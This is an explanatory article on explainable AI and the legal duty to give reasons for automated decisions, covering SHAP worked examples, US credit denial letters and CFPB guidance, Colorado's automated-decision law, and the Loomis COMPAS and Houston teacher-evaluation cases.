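# Explainable AI and the demand that automated decisions be justified to courts, hospitals and regulators

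## Why institutions ask for reasons, and what explainable AI offers them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that tries to give people understandable accounts of what AI systems do. It exists because many of those systems are opaque. A machine-learning procedure derives their rules from a large set of past examples, and the resulting model may consist of millions of numbers that no one can read as a line of reasoning. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use such models in decisions that their staff would otherwise have to make and, in many cases, justify. The field's methods are technical, but much of the demand for explanations is legal and professional, and long predates computers.

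When a bank refuses a woman a loan because a model scored her application too low, four people may want the refusal explained. One is the applicant. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists the questions of someone in her position: is she being treated fairly, and what could she do differently next time? She may want recourse, which means changing her circumstances to get a different decision, or contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong and seeking to have it reversed. Advice to pay off a credit card may help her get the next loan, but it doesn't show whether the bank was entitled to refuse this one.

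If the applicant sues, a judge has to decide whether the refusal was lawful, and the question may be as narrow as whether her race affected the outcome. The loan officer, who sees the score before the letter goes out, needs to know whether to rely on it or whether the model has missed something in her file. The bank examiner, a government official who inspects banks, is less concerned with one applicant and has to check the model as a whole. *TED* (2018), a paper on teaching AI systems to explain themselves, describes regulators as concerned with safe and fair decisions across society. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that regulators and auditors may expect rigorous documentation, though validation reports would not help the applicant.

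The bank also has more reason to satisfy some of these people than others. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that companies have an incentive to build explanations that are useful to the people making decisions, but no similar incentive to serve the people affected by them. The explanation that would help the applicant most may also lose the bank money or lead to a lawsuit.

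### What reasons are for

No institution explains every decision, because explaining takes time. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) found that American society and law tend to oblige a decision-maker to explain under three conditions: the decision affects somebody else, knowing that it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. For example, an investor doesn't have to explain his strategy to anyone if he loses his own savings, but he probably does if he loses a client's.

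Institutions do not always require reasons. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it, so that the defendant can find and challenge any error, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, who mostly do not have to explain theirs in return. Katz and Zamir (2025) observe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or with none at all.

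When an institution gives reasons for a decision, it makes an appeal possible, since people can't easily rebut reasons they have never heard. Giving reasons exposes errors, sometimes before the decision is final, because people who expect to justify a choice have cause to make it more carefully. It also supports equal treatment, because a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. For example, a bank that refuses one applicant because her debts exceed half her income has more or less committed itself to refusing the next applicant in that position, and anyone can check whether it did.

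Professionals need reasons for the decisions they are personally responsible for. The legal scholar Deeks (2019) counts doctors among the people affected by opaque algorithms, alongside criminal defendants with long sentences and military commanders considering autonomous weapons. According to Mansi and colleagues, doctors who make the final decision are fully liable for harm from decisions made with a hospital's own AI system. These doctors need to know enough to reject the system's advice and to defend having done so.

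In all of these cases, people use an explanation as a means to something else. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argue that lawyers and computer scientists differ mainly in how they treat transparency. European law treats it as a means to other things, such as accountability, while XAI researchers tend to treat it as an end in itself. They also distinguish trustworthiness from accountability, which people often confuse. A trustworthy system gives its user good grounds for accepting an output as correct, and an accountable one lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. The loan officer mostly needs trustworthiness, while the judge mostly needs accountability.

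### Why machine-learned models break the practice

People use the term "black box" for different complaints, which call for different remedies. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) contains the most useful classification of these complaints.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. The applicant may not know that a score exists, or the bank may guard the formula as a trade secret. This has little to do with machine learning, since a lender can keep paper rules just as secret, and disclosure would solve it. But most people cannot read source code, so they may still lack the expertise to understand what is disclosed. Mansi and colleagues cite research on public defenders who struggled to challenge forensic software even when they had its performance evaluations. This problem is also an old one, and a competent expert witness can partly solve it.

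Complexity is harder to deal with. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that a person cannot work out in their head what it would do with a given input. They tie this to four mathematical properties, which are easiest to see in a credit score:

- *Linearity*: each extra thousand dollars of income adds the same number of points.
- *Monotonicity*: more income never lowers the score if it ever raises it.
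- *Continuity*: one extra dollar never makes the score jump.
- *Dimensionality*: this is the number of variables, and people lose track of how they interact as it grows.

A learned model can fail on all four counts. Extra income might raise a nurse's score, lower the score of a contractor who has just changed jobs, and make no difference for anyone under thirty. The bank could publish every number in such a model and the applicant still wouldn't understand the decision.

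Some models are easy to read but rely on rules that no person would offer as a reason. Suppose a lender's model marks down everyone who fills in the form in capital letters, because such people have defaulted more often. The rule is simple and public, but no loan officer would give it to an applicant as a reason, and a judge would struggle to decide whether it was a harmless pattern or a proxy for something unlawful. Selbst and Barocas call this property nonintuitiveness. They doubt that requiring models to use causes instead of correlations would remove it, since the true causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

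Selbst and Barocas argue that credit law, European data protection law and the technical methods all focus on complexity. A method that overcomes complexity can show people what the rule is, but not whether it is defensible. To judge that, Selbst and Barocas would look at records of how the developers built the model and what alternatives they rejected. The argument seems right, though it matters less to an applicant who only wants to qualify next time, because she can use a strange rule as well as a sensible one.

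### What explainable AI supplies

There are two broad ways to provide reasons for a model's output. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read and apply directly, like a table of bus fares by age and zone. The other is to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate procedure. Many of these procedures only vary the inputs and observe how the output changes. Others also use the numbers inside the model, but the model itself remains as hard to read as before. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" for policymakers and prefer interpretable models, though they concede that these will sometimes be less accurate.

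Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, as when a courier says that a parcel is late because the van broke down. A global explanation covers how the whole model behaves, as when the courier says that parcels to the islands always take two days longer. One person may need both. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and later its reasoning about a particular patient. Selbst and Barocas warn that people readily mistake a local explanation for a global one. For example, a loan applicant who is told that the bank rejected her because of her short employment history might conclude that it rejects everyone with a short history, which may be false.

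Explainable AI offers several main types of method. Feature attribution methods, such as the widely used SHAP, give each input a number for its share in the output. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near one case and presents the simple model as the explanation. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image said to have influenced the model most. Counterfactual explanations state how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change. With language models, people often read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal parts and connections that produced an output.

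Any of these can yield an account that is convincing and wrong. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a guest who leaves a party because it is dull, but says he has a train to catch in the morning, gives an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a way to measure faithfulness. Let *x* be the loan application, *f* the bank's model, and *eₓ* the simple rule offered to explain the model's decision on *x*. The explanation is locally faithful if *eₓ(x′) = f(x′)* for applications *x′* that differ only slightly from *x*. An examiner could run this check over thousands of applications and count how often the explanations hold. Many explanations might fail, but the test compares only outputs, and two procedures can agree on every application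 near *x* yet compute their answers differently. Plausibility is measured by asking people, and a high rating gives no information about *f*.

To judge an explanation of an automated decision, we need to know who asked for it, what they received, whether it was faithful to the model, and whether it served their purpose. A faithful explanation can still fail to serve its purpose, since a printout of a model's four thousand weights is useless to a loan applicant. A rough approximation may be good enough for a loan officer deciding whether to give a file a second look, but useless as evidence in court.

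### Human reasons and machine reasons

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that explainable AI rests on a mistake about what reasons do. They identify four functions of reason-giving in law: improving the decision, enabling due process, respecting the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. In their view, most of these work through pressure on a human decision-maker, who slows down, worries about colleagues and reviewers, and feels bound by earlier statements. Explanations put no such pressure on a model, since its prediction is finished before the explanation exists and the explanation does not alter it. They also say that current methods fall short on due process because they give laypeople clues that an expert would have to interpret.

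The remaining purpose of explanations is to give decisions authority. They think machine explanations are too effective at this, and that the applicant's letter may mainly serve to stop her asking questions. They cite experimental evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey of the research literature, in which work on making explanations persuasive had grown sharply while work on transparency had levelled off.

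The argument is weakest on who makes the decision. The bank's staff chose the model, its inputs and the cut-off score, and a duty to explain refusals could make them choose more carefully. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that such a duty may have some effect on designers and deployers but suspect that the effect is small, though they offer no measurement of it.

Another reply is that the reasons people give can be unreliable too. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the ruling under appeal differed by 45 percent between the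 two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. In XAI terms, those reasons were plausible but unfaithful post-hoc explanations.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) conclude from such evidence that critics hold AI to a standard of transparency that people do not meet. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the reasoning into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Someone who accepts the first premise can still reject the second, because if judges and models are both too opaque, the sensible response might be to demand more transparency from both.

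There is also evidence that writing down reasons before a decision can reduce human bias. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports experiments with serving judges in China. A prompt designed to make the judges dislike a defendant had significantly less effect on those who had to write their reasons before deciding. A forced pause for deliberation helped about as much, so the time may have mattered more than the writing. When judges delegated the writing to someone else, their biases grew stronger. Post-hoc explanation resembles this delegation, since one procedure makes the decision and another composes the reasons.

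An examiner can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge's. For example, the examiner can resubmit an application that a bank's model refused, changing only the applicant's race, and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't reveal any trade secrets, but the bank must have stored the inputs and kept that version of the model. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons when a patient sues, but an automated system may leave nothing to examine if its designers made no provision for explanation.

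Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for the present, AI systems meet a standard similar to the one that people already meet. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, takes the same position on administrative decisions. It argues on practical grounds that if the ordinary duty to give reasons stays in place, the agency remains fully responsible for its decision however it reached it, and the citizen can question the agency in ordinary language. The official who answers will still need some account of what the model did, and will usually have to get it from one of the methods above.

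## The credit denial letter in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before machine learning reached the industry. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it amended the act to cover race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and to give applicants a right to a statement of reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. An official commentary interprets the regulation.

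Lawyers call the refusal an adverse action and the letter an adverse action notice. The same rules apply when a lender closes one customer's account or cuts her credit limit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the lender must give specific principal reasons, and that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law in effect requires a faithful explanation, because a lender that gives a merely plausible reason breaks the rule.

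The lender can put the reasons in the letter or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a finance company had told a car buyer too little when it wrote that his credit references were insufficient. The rules don't set a number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. The lender has to disclose a reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

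Congress had two purposes in requiring lenders to explain a credit denial, and the CFPB traces both to a 1976 Senate report. The first was to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, because they would know they had to explain a refusal. The second was to tell applicants enough to improve their credit (recourse) or correct a mistake (contestation).

She may get a separate list under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the lender used a credit score based on a consumer report, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four, in order of their effect. This list doesn't satisfy ECOA, which entitles her to the reasons for the refusal itself. The lender may have refused her because of something outside the credit score, such as her income.

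### How a scorecard produces reasons

For decades, lenders usually automated credit decisions with a scorecard, a table that assigns points to facts about the applicant. A credit history of two years might earn 30 points and one of ten years 80. The lender adds up the points and approves the loan if the total reaches a pass mark. Each factor has a reason code, a number linked to a stock phrase such as "length of credit history". When the total falls short, software works out which factors lost the applicant the most points and prints their phrases in the denial letter.

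The software determines whether a factor lowered an applicant's score by comparing her points on that factor with a benchmark. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender may use the average for all applicants or the average for those whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These two comparisons can produce different letters. Suppose that the pass mark is 180 and an applicant scores 135:

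| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 65 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| Debt compared with income | 45 | 60 | 15 | 70 | 25 |
| Recent late payments | 60 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 2 |
| Total | 135 | 195 | 60 | 182 | 47 |

The applicant's main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with all applicants, but debt when she is compared with those who just passed. The lender can list either reason first and still comply with the commentary, and it doesn't have to tell her which comparison it made. Her refusal has no single main reason until someone decides what counts as a normal application. Opacity can't be the cause of this ambiguity, because a scorecard is about as interpretable as a model gets.

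### Dividing up a score that does not add up

The scorecard method doesn't work for a machine-learned model, because the effect of one fact often depends on others, so income has no fixed number of points to compare. Many lenders and software firms have turned to SHAP instead. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners whose contributions depend on one another. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the rule to machine learning in 2017, treating the facts about a case as the partners and the model's output as the proceeds.

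SHAP reveals the facts about the applicant one at a time and records how much the model's average score moves at each step. The order matters, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a fact *i*, such as her debt, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the SHAP value of fact *i*, the share of the score that the method assigns to it.
- n is the number of facts that the model uses.
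- S is a set of facts already revealed, not including *i*. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the average score when the model has the applicant's own values for the facts in S, and values from a comparison group for everything else.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average when we reveal fact *i* as well.
- |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! is a weight. There are n! orders in which to reveal all the facts, and the weight is the fraction of them in which exactly the facts in S come before *i*. (The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.)

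Suppose a model uses only debt and income to score applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The bank lends at 0.78 or above, and our applicant scores 0.10. The bank first compares her with all applicants, whose average score is 0.60. If we give each of them her debt but keep their own incomes, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If we instead give them her income but keep their own debts, it falls from 0.60 to 0.50. With both her debt and her income, everyone scores 0.10.

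With two facts there are two orders, so each weight is ½. Revealing debt first moves the average from 0.60 to 0.40, and revealing it after income moves the average from 0.50 to 0.10:

Debt: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.60) + (0.10 − 0.50)] = ½ × [−0.20 − 0.40] = −0.30

Income: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.60) + (0.10 − 0.40)] = ½ × [−0.10 − 0.30] = −0.20

The two values add up to −0.50, the difference between her score of 0.10 and the average of 0.60. SHAP values always add up this way, which makes them attractive to anyone who has to explain a whole score. The letter would give debt as the first reason.

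Now the bank compares her with applicants who only just qualified. Their average score is 0.80. It falls to 0.60 when her debt is substituted for theirs, to 0.40 when her income is, and to 0.10 when both are.

Debt: ½ × [(0.60 − 0.80) + (0.10 − 0.40)] = ½ × [−0.20 − 0.30] = −0.25

Income: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.80) + (0.10 − 0.60)] = ½ × [−0.40 − 0.50] = −0.45

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just qualified |
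|---|---|---|
| Average score with nothing known | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| With her debt known | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| With her income known | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| With both known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SHAP value of debt | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| SHAP value of income | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| First reason in the letter | Debt | Income |

The first reason in the letter has changed from debt to income, although the model, the applicant and her score are the same. Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored below a typical applicant, and the other why she scored below people who just qualified for the loan. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, though it has no priority in the commentary.

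On an ordinary scorecard, SHAP gives the same shortfalls as the scorecard method, because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. This is a fair argument for treating SHAP as a successor to the methods in the commentary. But the commentary doesn't mention SHAP, and when a model's factors interact, it's less clear what would count as "substantially similar" results.

Calculating the values involves other choices that the applicant never sees. With thirty inputs there are more than a billion possible sets of facts, so software often has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. Giving one person's debt to another can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a student with a tiny income and a very large mortgage, and the model's scores for them still enter the average. An analyst can avoid this by averaging only over real people whose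 debts resemble the applicant's, but this can change the values again.

The SHAP values are also a poor guide to what she should do next. Debt is her first reason when she is compared with all applicants, but giving her their debts without changing her income raises the average score only to 0.50, well short of 0.78. If the letter cites her income instead, giving her the incomes of people who just qualified raises the average only to 0.60. In this example neither change is likely to be enough without the other, and she wouldn't learn that from a letter that lists "debt" and "income".

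### What the CFPB told lenders with complex models

The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which are policy statements to all the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Circular 2022-03, of May 2022, concerned lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB said that ECOA applied to these lenders in full, and that they could not use a complex model to refuse credit if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

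Regulation B comes with sample letters that contain a checklist of common reasons for denial, and a lender can tick the nearest one instead of giving the real reason. This is more tempting when a decision uses hundreds of variables, because someone has to sort them under a few familiar phrases. In Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, the CFPB said that a lender may use the checklist only if the reasons it ticks are the real ones. Otherwise the lender has to change the form or tick "other" and write in the actual reason.

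The circular's examples show how specific the CFPB wanted lenders to be. If a model marks an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged a similar practice at the card company CompuCredit, which it said had reduced credit lines partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

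The main objection came from Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. They accepted the rule about the checklist, which they described as decades old, but objected to the extra detail about shopping. Under the official commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". They argued that a lender that must itemise a customer's purchases is in effect explaining how and why those purchases counted. They added that the CFPB had called specificity "particularly important" for complex algorithms, although Circular 2022-03 had applied one standard to every kind of model.

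They had a point about the wording, since neither ECOA nor Regulation B sets a higher standard for algorithms. But the shopping example seems easier to defend than they allowed. "Purchases at pawn shops" names a factor, just as "length of residence" does, without saying how it affected the score. If the model's input was spending at pawn shops, "purchasing history" describes a much larger category that the lender may not have scored at all. The CFPB also argued that applicants have a greater need to know exactly which factor it was because lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters.

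Mogilnicki and Stein also complained that the CFPB had consulted nobody, and that guidance made this way encourages each new administration to rescind the last one's work. Nineteen months later, on 12 May 2025, the CFPB under a new administration published a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, withdrawing dozens of guidance documents, including both circulars. The circulars were still withdrawn in June 2026, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

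The CFPB gave three grounds for the withdrawals in its Federal Register notice. It now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes required, so it had less use for guidance. And it thought that nobody had good reason to rely on documents that were not binding. The CFPB complained that much past guidance had departed from the statutes, but did not specifically criticize the two circulars. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", since its review of the documents was to continue.

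The withdrawal left the duty to give reasons in place, because the circulars had never created it. Circular 2023-03 states that it imposes no legal requirements on anyone outside the CFPB. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations had not changed. Refused applicants can still sue, state attorneys general and other banking regulators can still enforce the law, and judges may still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. A lender that ticks the closest reason on a form instead of giving the actual one still breaks the rule, since the official material attached to Regulation B warns against doing so, but the CFPB is less likely to take action against it.

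### Whether the letters work

The dispute offers little evidence about what the letters achieve. The CFPB cited the 1976 Senate report and the *Fischl* decision for the letters' value in deterring discrimination and educating applicants, but these sources show only what the letters were meant to do, not whether they do it. Mogilnicki and Stein offered no measurements either.

An examiner with access to the model could test the letters' accuracy fairly easily. The examiner could take a thousand refused applications, improve the factor listed first in each letter, and see whether the scores rise more than after an equal improvement to a factor omitted from the letter. Usefulness would take longer to measure, because researchers would have to follow refused applicants to find out whether they understood their letters, changed what the letters mentioned, and got credit the next time. Without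 such results, we know that the law requires faithful reasons but not how often applicants receive them.

A single denial letter can be accurate and still conceal discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve had warned about the use of rent and employment records in lending decisions, which can act as proxies for unlawful discrimination. Suppose a model marks down renters who have moved often, and most of them belong to one ethnic group. A letter that gives "rental history" as the reason is true, but nobody can detect the pattern without comparing many applicants. That comparison is a job for the bank's own staff or an examiner, who work under separate guidance on checking models.

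PYMNTS also noted that the applicant's rights depend on where the lender got the rental record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender has to name the company that supplied it, which tells her where to dispute an error. Her rights are different if the lender got the record another way, so two people refused over the same mistake about unpaid rent may have quite different chances of correcting it.

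### What Colorado adds

Colorado has tried to give people more help after a refusal. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed a law on automated decisions, replacing a broader 2024 AI act that had never taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delayed it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

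Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending along with jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and public services. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people, so it still covers a bank whose loan officer signs off on the model's score. The bank must tell customers in advance that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, the bank has thirty days to explain its decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used.

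She can then ask the bank to correct false data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. The right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. She can have the bank remove a debt that isn't hers from its records, but if she thinks the model gives her real debts too much weight, she has to rely on the human review.

The Colorado General Assembly required that review to be done by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. For an opaque model, the bank will probably have to get those factors from a method like SHAP. The choice of comparison group could therefore affect the review as well as the letter, because a reviewer who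 believes that debt caused the denial will look hardest at the debt records.

Colorado's notice requirement applies in addition to the federal one. The state requires a description of the system's role, while ECOA requires the principal reasons for the refusal, so a lender could satisfy one without the other. The act lets a lender use its federal letter for both purposes, but only if the letter also meets the state's requirements. The lender can add a short statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and exercising the new rights. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant that it is doing so. A refused applicant can sue under ECOA, but only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado act.

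How much a Colorado applicant will learn depends partly on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. He published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted, but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding. Banking groups were among those worried about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

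## Risk scores and secret formulas before the courts

An American lender that refuses a loan because of a credit score normally has to tell the applicant which key factors lowered the score. When Eric Loomis faced prison in Wisconsin in 2013, the judge had a score for how likely he was to commit another crime, but Loomis was not given a list of the factors behind it. His appeal led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American ruling on secret formulas in sentencing.

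### What Loomis could see

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, saying he only drove the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Together they carried up to seventeen and a half years. Before sentencing him, the judge ordered a background report, which included an assessment from a program called COMPAS.

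The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of committing a violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

The scores describe how people with similar records tend to behave, so they can be misleading about an individual. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and had done badly under supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if he had never been violent.

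Loomis's copy of the assessment included 21 questions about his record, with the answers. It listed twelve previous arrests, for example, and four new charges or arrests while on probation. But Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the answers. If Loomis had been arrested only nine times, he could have proved the mistake but not that it changed his score.

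The judge ruled out probation. He cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment, which he said suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

### The due process argument

The US Constitution guarantees due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty. In Wisconsin this includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his gender into account.

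Loomis relied mainly on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of information the defence lawyers never saw. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain that information. Loomis said the hidden formula put him in the same position.

All seven Wisconsin justices disagreed. They pointed out that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could check the answers about his record, and could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. This is a good answer to the complaint that the judge knew something Loomis didn't, but a weaker one to the complaint about accuracy, because neither of them could see how the scores were calculated and check the calculation for mistakes.

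The justices had to rely on conflicting outside research to judge COMPAS's accuracy. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. Researchers in California reported in 2007 that there was no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, though a 2010 study there was more favourable. An analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS was far more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants than for white ones, a finding Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own, and the court said it could not assess the science.

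Because the formula was secret, the two sides also couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said it compared men with other men, and women with other women. These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a man and a woman have identical records that earn 60 points. If the formula adds points for being male, he scores higher. If it compares each of them with their own sex, and 60 points is common among men but rare among women, she scores higher.

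The court decided that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on his gender. But it never established which method COMPAS used to account for gender, so it approved a calculation without knowing whether that calculation had raised or lowered Loomis's score.

### Whether a warning can replace an explanation

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision outside prison. A judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits, along with five cautions:

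- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no study has confirmed its accuracy for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
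- The developer intended COMPAS for the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing.

These cautions are useful but the same for every defendant. A judge who reads them learns that a score of eight might be wrong, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, or which part of his record produced it. An explanation of the score could have given Loomis something specific to dispute. For instance, if he had learned that four probation violations accounted for most of it, he could have argued that they were minor.

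Loomis's case also casts doubt on the effectiveness of written warnings. His background report already said that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor still told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation.

At a later hearing, the judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that the scores only reinforced what he had already concluded. The justices accepted this and found that he had given the scores "little or no weight". He may have been right, but nobody can rerun his decision without the scores. Spamann and Klöhn found in an experiment that judges' written reasons can omit things that influenced them, so a judge's own account is weak evidence of how much a score mattered. The requirement to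 give independent reasons has the same weakness, because a judge can usually find other reasons for a sentence that the score has influenced.

Two justices wrote separately about these problems. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, because relying on it would violate due process. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a defendant would find it hard to prove which one a judge had done.

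Justice Abrahamson thought judges should have to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted her court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused without giving a reason. She called this a mistake, since the court "needed all the help it could get".

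### Checking a score instead of explaining it

A year later, teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret formula. From 2011 to 2016, the city's school district evaluated them partly with EVAAS, a system that used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. Courthouse News reported that the district had announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

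The software company SAS ran EVAAS and kept the algorithm secret. According to Education Week (2017), neither the district nor the teachers could see how SAS had calculated the scores or verify that they were accurate. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, arguing that Texas law entitled teachers facing dismissal to enough detail to show that the decision was a mistake.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the case as a conflict between the secrecy of commercial algorithms and the teachers' right to due process. He noted that a score could be wrong for many reasons, including data-entry mistakes and software glitches, and refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair.

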